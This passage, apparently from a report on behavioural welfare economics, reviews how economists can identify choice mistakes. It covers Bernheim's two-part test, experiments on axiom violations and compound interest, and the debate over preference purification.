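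Economists can rule out some of these possibilities by assumption, but they may still learn very little about what people prefer. *On the Welfare (Ir)Relevance of Two-Stage Models* (Freer and Nosratabadi, 2024) examines four models in which people first make a shortlist and then choose the best option on it. The paper applies them to experimental data with 45 possible comparisons between pairs of options. Assuming that people considered every option, their choices revealed a preference in 63% of the comparisons on average. Under the most informative of the four models, the figure was 2%.

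The share of comparisons revealed is so low because if a woman orders a burger but may have overlooked the soup, her order doesn't show that she prefers the burger to the soup. In one of the models, we can tell that she noticed an option only if removing it changes her choice. Suppose she orders the burger from a menu of burger, soup and salad, but orders the soup when there is no salad. She must have noticed the salad and preferred the burger to it. If someone's choices are fully consistent, they never change in this way, so we can't use the model to infer anything about her preferences. When Freer and Nosratabadi added the assumption that people always compare at least two options, the share of comparisons revealed rose to about 20%.

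Dalton and Ghosal (2011), in *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare*, are more hopeful about choice data. In their model, what a person does changes her state of mind, but she chooses as if that state would stay the same. For example, a drink adds 1 to her welfare and being drunk takes away 2. Whatever state she is in, a drink seems to add 1, so she drinks and ends up with −1 instead of the 0 she would have had sober.

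Dalton and Ghosal prove that people who overlook some effects of their choices will usually behave differently from people who foresee them all. With data from two different situations, an analyst can sometimes show that a choice was against the person's interests, but only if the model correctly describes how she decides. They acknowledge that a person can also act against her interests consistently. If a woman drinks at every opportunity, for example, her choices alone will not look odd.

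### Bernheim's two-part test

Bernheim breaks the circle with evidence about what people understand. He classes a choice as a mistake if it meets two conditions:

1. The person chose on an understanding of the options that conflicts with the information she has. He calls this *characterization failure*.
2. There is another available option that she would choose instead if she understood the options correctly.

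In his main example, Norma chooses between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She has looked inside both but misremembers the yellow box as containing bananas. She likes bananas more than apples, so she takes the yellow box.

Her belief conflicts with what she saw, so her choice meets the first condition. To check the second, we let her look inside again. If she now takes the red box, her original choice was a mistake. But she may like pears more than apples too and keep the yellow box, in which case her original choice was right even though her reason for it was wrong.

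The analyst can tell whether Norma made a mistake if they know that she had forgotten the pears and which box she takes once she remembers them. They don't have to assume anything about how she ranks fruit, or find out that she was expecting bananas.

Bernheim calls Norma's choice between boxes an *indirect judgement*, because she wants a box only for what is in it. Her choice between fruits is a *direct judgement*, at least if fruit is what she ultimately cares about. Psychology gives many reasons to doubt people's indirect judgements. But if Norma knows what apples and pears are like and prefers apples, an analyst who thinks she should prefer pears merely disagrees with her.

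An American visitor to London looks left, sees no traffic, and steps in front of a bus coming from the right. This seems to be an obvious mistake, but calling it one because nobody wants to be hit by a bus assumes we know the man's preferences, which a test for mistakes is supposed to avoid. His regret afterwards isn't enough to show a mistake either, since we would need a reason to trust his later view over his earlier one.

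The pedestrian looked only to the left, people often cross roads out of habit, and he says he thought it was safe. These facts are good evidence that he misunderstood his situation. When he looks both ways, he waits for the bus to pass, which meets the second condition.

Bernheim and Rangel apply similar reasoning to addiction. One system in the brain learns which sights, sounds and smells predict a reward. Addictive drugs disrupt this system, so it exaggerates the connection. A drinker who walks past her usual bar may therefore expect much more from a drink than it will give her. This is evidence of characterization failure when such cues are present. To show that having the drink was a mistake, we would also need evidence of what she chooses when the cues are absent.

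### When a change of frame is not enough

Finding that people choose differently under another frame doesn't meet the first condition. In a study Bernheim discusses, Chetty, Looney and Kroft found that shoppers bought less when price labels included sales tax than when the shop added it at the till. The researchers treated the choices made with the full price on the label as the sound ones.

The study's own survey found that shoppers generally knew about the tax. They may have forgotten to take it into account, which would be a misunderstanding. Or the new labels may have made them think about handing money to the government and enjoy the purchase less, in which case they would have chosen differently without misunderstanding anything. Bernheim concludes that the study assumed characterization failure without proving it.

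The test can work even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose Norma has just taken a physics exam and would pay up to $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if she passes. We can't say whether $60 is too low, because we don't know her chance of passing, and she may want the money more if she fails and needs cheering up. But suppose she remembers passing 70% of her earlier science tests when she actually passed 90%. If she would pay $80 after we remind her of her record, her faulty memory made her undervalue the ticket. At a price of $70, she would have turned the ticket down and lost $10 by her own valuation.

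This assumes that the reminder only corrected her memory. If we also told her to believe in herself, we couldn't be sure that the extra $20 came from the facts.

### Does "misunderstood" bring a value judgement back in?

Identifying a mistake does, to some extent, require assumptions about what the person prefers. Almost everybody misunderstands something about almost everything they buy, so the analyst has to decide which misunderstandings matter. It probably matters if a worker thinks her pension fund can never lose money, but probably not if she gets the name of the fund's manager wrong. That judgment depends on what she cares about, so the analyst needs to know something about her aims. Bernheim suggests asking people, and points out that it is easier to learn whether they care about something than how much. The analyst can also rule out any misunderstanding whose correction wouldn't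 change the choice, such as the manager's name if the worker would choose the same fund after learning it.

The American in London poses a harder problem because he knows British traffic comes from the right but doesn't use this knowledge when he steps into the road. To count his choice as a mistake, we have to let "misunderstanding" include a failure to apply what one knows.

It is then hard to know which other choices to count as mistakes. A woman who skips the gym on Friday knows that exercise is good for her. She may have failed to apply this knowledge, or she may have taken it into account and decided she would rather rest. An analyst who approves of exercise will be tempted to choose the first explanation. We have separate evidence of what the pedestrian overlooked, because he never looked to the right. Without similar evidence about the woman, calling her choice a misunderstanding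 just restates the analyst's opinion of exercise.

Bernheim and colleagues discuss a similar claim, that people drink too much soda because they give their health too little weight. We could support it by showing that people misunderstand the choice, because they don't think about their health when they buy soda, underestimate the risks, or don't realise how illness would affect their lives. But if someone knows the risks, has thought about them and still thinks the soda is worth it, no further fact will show that they are mistaken.

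The test therefore relies on the value judgement that people's informed choices should count. Someone who thinks the government should protect the man's health regardless of what he wants will reject that judgement. But the judgement doesn't favour any particular option, so an analyst can accept it without first deciding whether the man should drink soda, which avoids circular reasoning.

### Mistakes that the test misses

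People can also fully understand their options and still fail to pick the best one, which Bernheim and colleagues call *optimization failure*. For example, a woman may understand how each of twenty insurance plans works but compare only three because she is tired.

An experiment with risky and riskless choices shows how much a test of understanding can miss. Before each choice, some participants had to fill in a table with the size and chance of each payment. They made errors in 11% of the tables for risky choices. When one option was a certain sum, participants chose it 75% of the time if they had filled in the table correctly and 67% of the time if they hadn't. This suggests that their caution didn't come from misreading the odds or the payments.

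But in the riskless tasks, where one option simply paid more, many participants who filled in the table correctly still chose the smaller sum. They knew what to enter in the table, but they may have done the arithmetic wrong or skipped it. If people can make such mistakes when there is no risk, they can presumably make them in risky choices too. Filling in the table correctly therefore doesn't show that their caution was sound.

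Bernheim and colleagues use evidence of misunderstanding only to exclude choices from the analysis. If someone answers every comprehension question correctly, we have found no reason to distrust her choice, but we haven't shown that it was right. They worry more about wrongly calling a sound choice a mistake than about missing a mistake, because another test may catch a mistake they miss.

### Evidence that someone misunderstood

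The simplest way to find out what people understand is to ask them. Before Norma chooses a box, we could ask her what is in each one. We could also listen to what she says afterwards. "I forgot there were pears in this box" would show what she misunderstood, whereas "I wish I had picked the red box" might only mean that she has changed her mind.

A question asked before the choice may make people think harder, and one asked afterwards may not show what they believed when they chose. Bernheim and colleagues asked some participants before and others afterwards. Both groups were about equally cautious, so the questions probably had little effect on their attitude to risk.

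Measures of attention and memory can help identify mistakes when people can't say what they overlooked. Voters, for example, tend to favour candidates near the top of a ballot. Bernheim suggests that researchers could track voters' eyes to see whether they read the lower names, or test whether they remember those names. To find out what voters would choose without the influence of order, researchers could offer the candidates in pairs, or arrange the names on a screen so that none comes first. If order doesn't affect choices within pairs, an analyst can rely on them without knowing exactly why long lists mislead people.

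To suspect that a dominated choice is a mistake, we need to assume only that people prefer more money to less. But the choice alone doesn't show whether the person misunderstood anything, as with the older employees who turned down their free match. The analyst should therefore also ask the person what she thought she was choosing.

### Letting people correct themselves

Another approach lets people judge their own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked whether people who break the standard rules of rational choice, known as axioms, think they have made a mistake. One of these rules is the independence of irrelevant alternatives. If you would pick the burger from a menu of burger, soup and salad, you should also pick it when there is no salad.

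Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, describe the experiment in detail and reanalyse its data. It had three stages:

- Participants decided which rules they wanted their choices to follow. The list included six standard axioms and six "control" rules that said the opposite. They had a reason to take this seriously, because a rule they selected might later make a choice for them and determine what they earned.
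- They chose between lotteries designed to reveal whether they would break the axioms.
- They saw where their choices conflicted with the rules they had selected. They could change the choice, drop the rule, do both, or leave things as they were.

Participants selected the standard axioms 85% of the time and the control rules only 10% of the time, so they weren't agreeing to whatever the experimenters showed them. But they broke the axioms about as often whether or not they had selected them.

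In the last stage, participants resolved 277 conflicts between their choices and the standard axioms, either by changing the choice to fit the axiom or by dropping the axiom. They changed the choice in 79% of these cases, compared with 36% for the control rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people often regard breaking an axiom as a mistake.

But the 79% leaves out 191 of the 468 conflicts, which participants didn't resolve in either of these ways. Out of all 468, they changed their choice to fit the axiom in 218, or about 47%. The corresponding figure for the control rules is about 20%. The difference is still large, but more than half of the conflicts lack a clear correction.

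The result also depends on the axiom. When Bayle and colleagues analysed the six axioms separately, they found a clear difference from the control rule only for the independence of irrelevant alternatives and for transitivity, which says that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. They then ran a new online experiment on the first of these with 451 people and confirmed the original findings, though the effects were smaller.

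The evidence does not show that people reject the other four axioms. The original laboratory study had only 110 participants, so it could easily have missed an effect on a single axiom. Stochastic dominance, one of the four, rules out picking a lottery if another gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. It is hard to see why anyone who wants money would object to this. Bayle and colleagues think people may not recognise that they have broken the more complicated rules, even when somebody points it out. If so, leaving a choice unchanged may not mean that the person endorses it.

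Self-correction has other limits as evidence of mistakes. Suppose a woman picks the burger from the full menu but the soup when there is no salad. She can make her choices consistent by changing either one, and the rule doesn't determine which one she should change. She may also revise a choice because the experimenters seem to expect it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) describes experiments of this kind as involving some "education" or "preaching". The control rules partly guard against this, but the standard axioms may simply sound more sensible than the control rules.

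Consistent choices can still be bad for the person making them. A worker who wrongly believes that her employer's stock is safe can choose it every time without breaking any rule of consistency. She won't correct the mistake until she learns more about the stock.

### Comparing two versions of the same offer

Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2022), in *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, developed a method that measures how much a misunderstanding costs people. It compares what they would pay for two offers that are worth the same but differ in how easy they are to understand. Bernheim illustrates it with these two:

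- $10 invested at 6% a day, compounded daily for 15 days
- $24 in 15 days

The first offer pays $10 × 1.06^15, or about $23.97, so the two offers are the same apart from rounding. But someone who doesn't understand compound interest might add 60 cents a day and expect only $19.

Suppose a woman would pay at most $18 today for the simple offer and $14 for the complex one. Both offers involve the same 15-day wait, so the wait gives her no reason to value them differently, however heavily she discounts it. We therefore don't need to know how patient she ought to be.

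The gap might still have a cause other than misunderstanding. For example, the word "invested" might make her think about saving and so change how she feels about the money. To check, the researchers test whether she understands compound interest. If she doesn't, they have a good reason to exclude her valuation of the complex offer and rely on her valuation of the simple one.

At a price of $16, she turns down the complex offer even though the same payment is worth $18 to her, so she loses $2. She can lose at most $4, the gap between her valuations. If the price is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $24, it will fall inside the gap one time in six, and she will then lose $2 on average, so her expected loss is about 33 cents. If a lesson cut the gap to $2, her expected loss would fall to about 8 cents. Halving the gap cuts the expected loss to a quarter, so large errors matter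 much more than small ones.

### When a lesson only seems to work

The researchers used this method to evaluate lessons about compound interest. People usually judge financial education by whether students know more afterwards and whether their behaviour moves in the expected direction. In an early version of the study, which Bernheim describes, one lesson met both tests. Participants understood compound interest much better, said they were using what they had learned, and put a higher value on the complex offers, but on average their decisions were no better.

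For example, suppose Ann and Ben would both pay $18 for the simple offer. Ben would also pay $18 for the complex one, but Ann would pay only $14. A rousing talk about the power of compound interest then raises what each would pay for the complex offer by $4. Ann now values it correctly at $18, but Ben values it at $22 and may pay up to $4 too much. Their average valuation has risen, as the teachers hoped, but Ben can now expect to lose as much as Ann could before the talk.

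In the early study, the lesson's motivational content changed participants' behaviour, while its explanations improved their knowledge. After the lesson, participants valued complex offers more highly, whether or not they had undervalued them before.

Later versions were more encouraging. In their 2021 working paper, Ambuehl and colleagues report that education improved decisions, but only when it included practice and feedback. The published paper compares two interventions that looked equally good by the usual measures, but only one reduced the average severity of people's errors.

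The method requires a simple version of the offer, and some real decisions may not have one. We also have to assume that people understand the simple version and care only about the payments. The method measures the harm from one misunderstanding, so it can miss other mistakes that affect how people value both versions. If the woman gives too little weight to everything in the future, for example, she will undervalue both offers, and the gap between her valuations won't show it.

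The decisions are also much simpler than saving for retirement. Bernheim answers that the aim is to compare lessons, not to measure how much people lose in real life. If a lesson doesn't help people with a simple question about compound interest, it is unlikely to help them with a pension, except by accident.

### What brain data can add

Brain measurements might help distinguish between two explanations that predict the same choices. In *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Zhu (2026) considers why teenagers start smoking. In Becker and Murphy's theory of rational addiction, they weigh the pleasure against all the later consequences, including addiction. In a rival theory, cues such as the sight of cigarettes push them into smoking against their long-run interests. Both theories can predict the same amount of smoking, the same response to an expected price rise and the same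 stated wish to quit.

Measuring brain signals could in principle tell the two theories apart. Some dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal or person expected and the reward they got, so theories that imply different expectations also imply different signals. Zhu doesn't think existing studies can distinguish the theories for teenage smoking. They mostly measure how smokers react to pictures and other cues, or they come from animals, so they don't show what happens when a teenager decides to buy cigarettes.

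Even clear evidence that a cue caused the smoker's purchase wouldn't settle what is good for her. We would still need a reason to give that purchase less weight. Bernheim's test provides one if the cue made her expect too much from the cigarette, but it assumes that informed choices should count, which brain scans can't establish. We also can't treat activity in the brain's reward system as a direct measure of welfare, because it varies with what people expect and how they feel.

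Zhu also shows how much a government can do without such data. The UK's Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026 restricts tobacco sales by date of birth. The government assessed the law by valuing longer and healthier lives, and used no brain measurements. Better brain data might have improved its explanation of why teenagers start smoking, but it would still have had to justify judging the law mainly by its effects on health.

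### Evidence and premises for the five warning signs

For each of the five warning signs, an analyst can collect a lot of evidence without knowing what the person prefers, but must still assume which choices or influences should count. Choices over time are the hardest case for the two-part test. The woman who plans on Monday to go to the gym and stays at home on Friday may understand her options perfectly on both days. If she does, neither choice is a mistake under the test, and the analyst needs some other reason to favour one.

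| Warning sign | What an analyst can observe without knowing preferences | Premise that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | Whether the person acted; whether she knew she could switch; what similar people get under another default | The default doesn't affect how good the outcome is, and an active choice is better evidence of her interests than inaction |
| Complexity | Errors about the options; different valuations of equivalent offers; dominated choices | Her informed judgement should count, and the facts she got wrong are ones that matter to her |
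| Limited personal experience | How often she has made the choice; what feedback she got; how choices change with experience | Experience taught people what suits them and did not merely change their tastes |
| Third-party marketing | Who promoted the option and what they gain; how much the promotion changed demand; whether buyers hold false beliefs; what experts buy | Some kinds of influence disqualify a choice and others don't, and enjoying a brand may or may not count as a benefit |
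| Choices over time | Whether plans and actions differ; whether she expects them to; whether she understands what delayed payments are worth | One moment's judgement should count for more than another's, or both should count |

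## What may be concluded from a flagged choice

Suppose a woman owns a mug and an experimenter offers to buy it. If he asks one way, she will sell at any price above $3. If he asks another way, she holds out for $5. The mug is the same, so the wording looks like a frame. An analyst who wants to know what the mug is worth to her could treat her answers in five ways:

| What the analyst does | What this requires | Value of the mug |
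|---|---|---|
| Keeps one choice as evidence | A reason to trust that choice over the other | $3 or $5 |
| Gives one choice less weight | An estimate of how likely each choice is to be a mistake | $4.50, if the $5 answer gets three times the weight of the $3 answer |
| Excludes a choice | Evidence that she misunderstood her options when she made it | $5, if she misunderstood only when she said $3 |
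| Replaces both with an estimate | A model of what she would choose without errors | Whatever the model implies, perhaps more than $5 |
| Reports a range | A decision about which frames are acceptable | $3 to $5 |

An analyst who has seen only one frame may keep the choice without realising that there was anything to decide. One possible compromise is to give a doubtful choice less weight, and Beshears and colleagues recommend giving "disproportionate weight" to people who are experienced or well informed. But they offer no formula for the weights, and the error rates that would justify one are seldom available. A weighted average can also be wrong for everybody. If the woman made a mistake in one frame and answered correctly in the other, the mug is worth either $3 or $5 to her, so a weighted average of $4.50 is certainly wrong. It may still be a reasonable guess for someone buying mugs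 for a thousand people like her.

Excluding a choice works only if another choice is left. Bernheim imagines that Norman, who knows little about finance, would save nothing if left alone, but 10% of his income after seeing advertisements with happy retirees on cruise ships. He doesn't understand his options in either case, so the analyst should exclude both choices. But suppose an adviser explains the options without recommending one, and Norman then chooses 8%. If he can have only 0% or 10%, he takes 10%. The analyst can conclude that Norman is better off with the advertisements than without them, although they make him save slightly too much. This conclusion rests on choices Norman made when he understood his options, so the analyst doesn't need an opinion about how much people ought to save.

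### Reporting a range

Sometimes an analyst finds no good reason to exclude either of two conflicting choices. Bernheim would keep both and accept an incomplete answer. If someone's price for an object varies between $3 and $5 across acceptable frames, owning it is worth at least $3 to her and at most $5. Giving her the object is worthwhile if it costs $2 and wasteful if it costs $6. If it costs $4, we can't tell from her choices. The range also gives no reason to think $4 is more likely than $3 or $5, because it only shows where her choices conflict.

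The rule behind the range is the *unambiguous choice relation*. The analyst first chooses the *welfare-relevant domain*, the set of choices they accept as evidence of what is good for the person. Option x ranks above option y if the person never chooses y in that domain when x is available. In Bernheim's example, Norma never takes a pear, a banana or an orange when she could have an apple, and never takes an orange when she could have anything else. Her choice between a pear and a banana depends on the frame. We can say that swapping her orange for any other fruit makes her better off, but not whether swapping her pear for a banana does. If all the choices in the domain are consistent, the rule gives the same ranking as ordinary revealed preference.

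Bernheim proves that no other rule meets three requirements:

- It must not go in a circle, ranking apples above pears, pears above bananas and bananas above apples.
- If a person never chooses y when x is available, x must rank above y.
- If the analyst has accepted a choice as evidence, the rule can't then imply that something else on the menu would have been better.

An analyst cannot rank two options by how often each is chosen. Suppose Norma takes the banana over the pear in nine frames out of ten. Ranking the banana higher would treat her choice of the pear in the tenth as a mistake, but the analyst has already checked for mistakes and kept that choice. Bernheim would have the analyst look again for evidence that Norma misunderstood something in the tenth frame.

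This requirement is strict. Tests of understanding miss some mistakes, and one mistaken choice that passes them is enough to make a clear ranking ambiguous, however many sound choices point the other way. In return, the analyst never overrules a choice without a stated reason. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) shows that no rule can rank more pairs of options without overruling some accepted choice.

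### When the range is too wide

The mug example is based on an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, which Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and asked whether they would sell it back for the same sums. Everyone could go home with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. If both frames are acceptable, an analyst can recommend giving out mugs that cost $2 each, but can't recommend for or against giving out mugs that cost $5.

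Present bias produces wide ranges too. The woman who plans an evening at the gym and then stays home makes conflicting choices whenever the benefit is between 4 and 8. An analyst who accepts both choices cannot say that going is better for her unless the benefit is above 8, twice the cost.

A policy conclusion can be clear even when one of the comparisons behind it gives a wide range of values. Bernheim describes a study of default contribution rates in 401(k) plans, where workers behaved as if changing their rate cost them an enormous amount, though this apparent cost might be very small in other frames. The choice of frame affects the evaluation of a default less than this range suggests, because only workers who switch incur the cost, and those who switched had much lower apparent costs than those who stayed. Suppose 10 employees out of 100 opt out, each at an apparent cost of $50, and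 the other 90 behave as if opting out would cost $2,000. Counting the costs in full subtracts $500, or $5 per employee, and ignoring them subtracts nothing. Neither calculation includes the $2,000, because those 90 employees don't opt out. In the study, the remaining ambiguity about which default was best was surprisingly small, though the researchers had to use theories of default effects to predict choices in frames they hadn't observed.

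An analyst can narrow a range only by finding grounds to exclude a frame. Testing additional acceptable frames either widens the range or leaves it unchanged, so a narrow range may just mean that few frames have been tested. Bernheim and Rangel concede that if an analyst counted every conceivable choice situation, inconsistency might make choice "essentially useless as a normative guide". They would therefore exclude situations that confuse or manipulate people. Infante and colleagues call the criterion "rather unhelpful" without such exclusions.

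That seems too harsh when a policy's cost falls outside the range, because the analyst then has an answer that holds under every acceptable frame. When the cost falls inside the range, the analyst can still say which frames favour the policy and which don't, so people who disagree about the policy will at least know what they disagree about.

### What other people chose

Averaging many people's choices can remove random errors, but not the effect of a frame they all share. Each median in the mug experiment summarises the answers of a whole group, and one is still more than twice the other. Averaging the two groups would give a figure that depended on how many people the experimenters put in each.

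Where errors do cancel out, Beshears and colleagues suggest that the average choice could serve as a default, or that people could be told what their peers chose and decide for themselves. Both approaches let people with unusual needs choose differently.

But the average may reflect an earlier default. If a firm enrolled everybody at 3% for ten years, most of its employees may be saving 3% because of inertia. Telling new employees that most of their colleagues save 3% would then present the firm's old decision as the considered judgement of its workforce. The average should come from people who made an active choice, or from a period before the default.

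### What people say about themselves

What people say can contradict what they do. At the firm where two-thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little, a third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did.

Beshears and colleagues think economists are wrong to dismiss self-reports as cheap talk, though they don't take them at face value either. The wish to make a good impression may affect what people say, but it also affects what they buy. Self-reports can also predict behaviour and show which choices to doubt. In an experiment with index funds, people who picked funds with high fees were less confident in their choice than people who picked funds with low fees.

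Bernheim is more sceptical, particularly about ratings of happiness or life satisfaction. He doubts that people have an overall level of well-being in mind, just as he doubts that they have a complete ranking of options. How they weigh the good and bad parts of their lives depends on the question. When Norma chooses for herself, she weighs things up to pick what is best for her, which is also the aim of a policymaker acting for her, whereas in a survey she is choosing words to answer a question.

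At a party, for example, Norma says she would be happier with wine than with soda, then takes the soda because she has to drive home. She has understood "happier" to mean how she would feel at the party, not whether she would get home safely. A broader question about life satisfaction might get her to consider the drive as well, but she might still weigh it against the wine differently than she does when she chooses. If she learned the word "satisfied" from parents who used it whenever she finished something difficult, her answer may mostly reflect her achievements.

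People also have reasons to misreport how happy they are. In pilot surveys by Bernheim and Jim Andreoni, very few people rated their current happiness below 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, though they often gave such ratings to times in the past. The researchers also asked one random group how happy they would feel after some bad event, and another how happy they would *say* they were. The second group gave higher numbers. These preliminary findings suggest that people know they overstate their happiness.

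Happiness ratings also have no fixed meaning. Most people expect to be extremely unhappy if they need a colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. People who have had one report being about as happy as everybody else, yet many would pay large sums to reverse it. They may have adapted, but Bernheim thinks it more likely that they now use the middle of the scale for what has become a normal day. A change in how someone feels and a change in how she uses the scale can produce the same answers, and even perfect survey data can't distinguish them without further assumptions.

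He still thinks self-reports are useful for predicting what people would choose if they understood their options. For instance, nobody makes a choice that noticeably changes the risk of an oil spill, so analysts can't infer from choices how much people would pay to prevent one. People's ratings of their lives in cleaner and dirtier places may help predict that amount. If their answers about happiness and life satisfaction differ, the analyst doesn't have to decide which is the right measure and can include both in the same statistical prediction, along with anything else that improves it.

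Only part of this criticism applies to the employees who said they saved too little, because they were comparing their savings rate with an ideal one rather than rating their happiness. People may leave things out of an ideal, as Norma left out the drive. An employee may mean that she would save more if her rent were lower. The survey is decent evidence that many employees wanted to save more, but not of how much more they would save once they saw the effect on their pay.

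### Advising where the measures agree

None of these methods is reliable on its own, so Beshears and colleagues propose a rule for using them together. A government or employer may advise people when the measures of their interests tend to coincide, provided people remain free to ignore the advice. When the measures are ambiguous or contradict each other, it should not intervene. They compare the adviser to a doctor, who knows more than the patient but whose advice the patient can reject. If they had to choose, they would pick leaving people alone over paternalism "without hesitation".

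Their example of the rule in practice is the Pension Protection Act of 2006, a US law that encouraged automatic enrolment in retirement plans. Active decisions, the choices of long-serving employees and workers' own statements all point towards enrolment, which supports making it the default. From this evidence, it is much less clear whether the default contribution should be 3% of pay or 10%. By the same rule, an employer might have good grounds for enrolling people but weak grounds for picking a particular rate.

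Agreement between measures is most convincing when they could have given different results. A worker's plan to save more and her statement that she ought to save more both come before she has had to live on less, so both may be wrong for the same reason. Evidence that she kept up a higher savings rate after trying it for a year would add more, because by then she would have experienced the sacrifice.

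Beshears and colleagues also count a default that people can leave as a form of advice. That is generous, because an employee who doesn't notice her default hasn't received any advice and can't overrule it as a patient overrules a doctor. In the Afghan experiment, even a default assigned by lottery had a large effect. An employer also can't stay out of the decision when the measures conflict, because employees who do nothing still end up either in the plan or outside it. Requiring an active decision comes closer to the rule's purpose, but it makes people choose when they may not be ready.

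### Does everyone have a preference to recover?

The most ambitious way to treat a flagged choice is to replace it with what the person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this *preference purification*. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who argued for nudging people towards better choices, describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

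In some cases, it is fairly uncontroversial to conclude that a person would have preferred another option. Infante and colleagues mention energy suppliers that sell the same product under different tariffs. If a household chooses a more expensive tariff because the prices were hard to compare, we can safely say that it would rather have paid less. We can rank the tariffs by price, whatever the household thinks of them. There is no such ranking for a mug and a sum of money, or for cake and fruit.

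Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) imagine a man called Joe in a cafeteria that sells cake and fruit. Joe takes whichever is at the front of the counter. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has all of Joe's tastes and feelings but knows everything, never reasons badly and has perfect self-control. They ask whether SuperReasoner would still be influenced by where the cake was.

If Joe made no errors, he would know exactly what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he would still have to decide how much enjoyment is worth how much health, and there may be no fact or calculation that settles this. If his reasons leave the matter open, he may still feel drawn to whichever is at the front, and Infante and colleagues can't find any principle of good reasoning that he would break by taking it. So even with all his errors removed, Joe's choice might still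 depend on the frame, in which case there would be no purified preference to recover.

If we insisted that a rational person must rank cake and fruit one way or the other, SuperReasoner could comply by picking a ranking arbitrarily. We would have no way of knowing which ranking he would pick, and it would be odd to say that Joe had held it all along.

Infante and colleagues conclude that preference purification treats people as rational agents trapped inside psychological shells. It attributes our inconsistencies to the shell but doesn't explain how the agent inside came to have consistent preferences. They find it surprising that behavioural economists take this consistency for granted. If the display changes Joe's choice by changing what he pays attention to, that explains the choice. Calling one pattern of attention correct and the other an error adds nothing to the explanation.

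### Hausman's reply

Hausman had defended purification as a way to measure welfare, though he has reservations about nudging. This report takes his reply to the criticism from *‘On the Econ within’* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), his opponents' answer to it. He argues that we can learn what Joe prefers from ordinary facts about him, without imagining an agent inside him. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, and we can conclude that he would be better off with the fruit. Hausman also suggests experiments that present people with their options in an unbiased way.

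Infante and colleagues answer by adding detail to Joe's story. Joe cares about his health, but he also thinks that small pleasures matter and that people can be too rigid about their resolutions. When he looks at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets the cake. But if he had come to the cafeteria without enough money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Somebody has to decide whether Joe's view at the mirror or his view at the counter reflects what he truly prefers. We could ask Joe, but his answer may also depend on whether he is at the mirror or the counter.

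They also doubt that experimenters can find an unbiased way to present the options. To learn which of two things a person prefers, we can ask her to choose between them or ask how much each is worth to her. Neither question is obviously biased, yet for some pairs, people tend to choose one thing and put a higher price on the other.

I think Hausman's argument works better for some people than for others. If Joe says he would rather have fruit at the mirror, at his desk and at the counter with the cake in front of him, his judgement stays the same across frames while his behaviour changes. That is good evidence that the cake was a mistake, and it doesn't depend on an inner agent. If his judgement changes along with his behaviour, Hausman's method has no stable judgement to use. An analyst can find out which case applies by asking Joe in more than one place.

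### Consistency as an outside standard

Purification can also be defended as a standard that an observer applies from outside. Philosophers use the term *structural rationality* for the requirement that a person's attitudes fit together, however the person arrived at them. Joe may believe that the position of food on a counter is no reason to eat it, and still prefer whatever is at the front. These attitudes fit together badly, and an observer can work out which changes would make them consistent. On this view, purified preferences are a consistent version of Joe's attitudes. The view doesn't assume that a rational agent inside Joe has already worked out those changes, so nobody has to explain that agent's psychology.

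This answers the objection about the inner agent, but it often leaves the analyst without a unique answer. Joe would be just as consistent if he always took the cake as if he always took the fruit. Sugden makes the same point about expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The theory requires a person to act on some consistent ranking, but it doesn't specify which one. Joe's other attitudes may help to decide. If he believes that health should always come before pleasure, only taking the fruit is consistent with that belief. If he has no such belief, consistency alone gives us no reason to replace the cake he chose with fruit.

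Joe may also see no need to be consistent. Sugden imagines someone who feels inclined towards a different option in each of two frames, knows that only the framing differs, and sees no reason to reconsider either choice. He thinks private citizens are entitled to take one decision at a time.

### An estimate that belongs to the planner

Public officials don't have the same freedom, because they have to justify their decisions to the people affected. A health service with a fixed budget, for example, must decide whether to spend more on chronic pain or on heart disease, and patients can't make this decision individually. The service may have to use conflicting survey answers.

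Suppose a woman with chronic pain says she would accept a risk of death of up to 10% for a treatment that would otherwise cure her. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, expected utility theory puts her present state at 0.90. But she may have been thinking of death as a loss compared with her present life, and people tend to give losses extra weight. If she gives them double weight, then at a 10% risk the possible gain just balances the possible loss when

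0.9 × (1 − u) = 2 × 0.1 × u

where u is the value of her present state. This gives u ≈ 0.82. A cure would then add 0.18 instead of 0.10, so treating chronic pain would look almost twice as valuable.

This is a simplified version of a method that Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed in 2001. They fit a model of how people actually choose, including the extra weight people give to losses and any distortion of probabilities, then remove those features. In their experiment, the correction greatly reduced the conflict between people's answers to two types of question about the same state of health. Sugden accepts this as evidence that the extra weight on losses caused the conflict, but it doesn't show that 0.82 is the woman's true value.

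He suggests reading the method as *regularisation*, turning inconsistent preferences into a consistent measure that a public body can use. The planner chooses a theory of how people behave, a standard of consistency for public decisions, and a way of getting from the first to the second. If the woman's preferences already met the standard, the method would not change them. On this reading, 0.82 is the planner's judgement about how best to represent her welfare, and other people can challenge it. Calling it her true preference would present a value judgement as a fact about her mind.

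The case for such an estimate is weaker when people can decide for themselves. The health service has to put some number on chronic pain, but an employer can ask each employee to choose how much to save instead of estimating how much she wants to save.

### What a planner would have to know

A planner who wants to improve on people's choices also needs to know how their preferences and errors are distributed, not just the average. Suppose a firm learns that its employees' saving rates are, on average, 4 percentage points below what would be best for them. If every employee is 4 points short, raising everyone's rate by 4 points solves the problem. But if half are 8 points short and the other half are saving the right amount, the same policy leaves the first half 4 points short and makes the second half save 4 points too much.

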